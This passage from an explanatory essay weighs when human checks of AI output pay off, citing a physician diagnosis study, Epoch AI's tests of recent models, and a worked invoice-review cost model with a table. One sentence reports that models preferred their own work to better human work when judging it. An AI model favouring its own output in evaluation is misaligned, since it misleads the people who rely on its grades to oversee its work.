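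An experiment with doctors shows how large the loss can be. In 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the second group. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because the researchers wrote careful prompts for it and the physicians had no training in prompting, but the physicians still gained almost nothing from access to a strong tool.

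Whether a human reviewer or the software is better changes as AI improves. A reviewer whose corrections improved the software's results in 2024 may be making them worse now, and a company that measured the effect only once would not notice.

People still do plenty of work better than machines. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks taken from its own work and published the results in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Human graders gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a company that chose between them on benchmarks alone would have missed a large difference.

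The weaknesses Epoch found were in the models' judgment. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on a model to grade its own work. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

Epoch's research is unusual work, and the people who do the job also set the standard, so an accounts office might get different results. The test also compared models with employees doing whole tasks. It gives a good reason to keep people deciding what to investigate and what the results mean, but less reason to have them approve each step.

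### What a check is worth

Whether a company should have someone check a machine's output depends on a handful of quantities, and it can estimate most of them. The average gain from one check is:

Net gain per check = p × d × L − c − (1 − p) × f × K

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the check itself. The last term, which is easy to forget, accounts for reviewers sometimes changing outputs that were right. In that term, f is how often they do so and K is the resulting loss. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that the best oversight also reduces the risks that people add by intervening.

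Suppose an accounts office processes 10,000 invoices a month and its software gets 0.5% of them wrong. A clerk catches 60% of the errors, each of which would cost $300. A check costs $2 of the clerk's time. The clerk also wrongly changes 1% of the good invoices, at $50 each for the delay and the apology to the supplier. (All of these figures are invented.)

Each check prevents an average loss of 90 cents, which is 0.005 × 0.6 × $300. It costs $2 in time and about 50 cents in bad changes, so the company loses about $1.60 on each invoice the clerk checks.

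Now suppose that 80% of the errors fall in a tenth of the invoices that the office can recognize in advance, such as those from new suppliers or with a changed bank account. The error rate in that tenth is 4%, and each check gains about $4.72. Over a month the results are:

| | Every invoice | The risky tenth | The other nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices checked | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
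| Errors caught | 30 of 50 | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Losses prevented | $9,000 | $7,200 | $1,800 |
| Cost of the clerk's time | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| Good invoices wrongly changed | About 100 | About 10 | About 90 |
| Cost of those changes | $4,975 | $480 | $4,495 |
| Net result | −$15,975 | +$4,720 | −$20,695 |

The clerk is equally skilled in all three columns, but about 23% of the changes are correct when the clerk checks every invoice, compared with about 71% when the clerk checks only the risky tenth. A study of this clerk's overrides could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which invoices the office passed along. This may partly explain why the field studies disagree, since planners who change 92% of their forecasts are bound to change many that were fine.

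If the clerk wrongly changed 2% of the good invoices, checking them all would lose money even if the clerk worked for free. Checking is more worthwhile when errors are more expensive. Checking every invoice would break even if each error cost about $830, which is why an office might check every payment over $50,000 but few of those under $500.

In practice, people are also worse at finding things that seldom appear, so the clerk would probably catch less than 60% of errors among 9,000 invoices that are nearly all correct, and more than 60% in the risky tenth. Unless the company works to keep reviewers alert, this makes checking every invoice look even worse.

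The plan's weakness is that the company has to recognize where the errors are, and it knows this only from past errors. If a software update starts causing mistakes with long-standing suppliers, nobody will be checking those invoices. To guard against this, the company could check a random sample of 100 of the other 9,000 invoices. This would lose about $230 a month and would usually find nothing. But if the error rate among those invoices rose to 5%, the sample would contain about five errors, and the clerk would probably catch three. Without the sample, the company would be losing about $135,000 a month without knowing it, so $230 is a reasonable price for the warning.

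The formula also treats every error as separate, but software often repeats the same mistake, as Michigan's did with averaged wages. If an error in the accounts office is the first of 101 with the same cause, catching it could be worth $30,300 instead of $300. To get the other $30,000, someone must also find the cause and keep the software from repeating the error.
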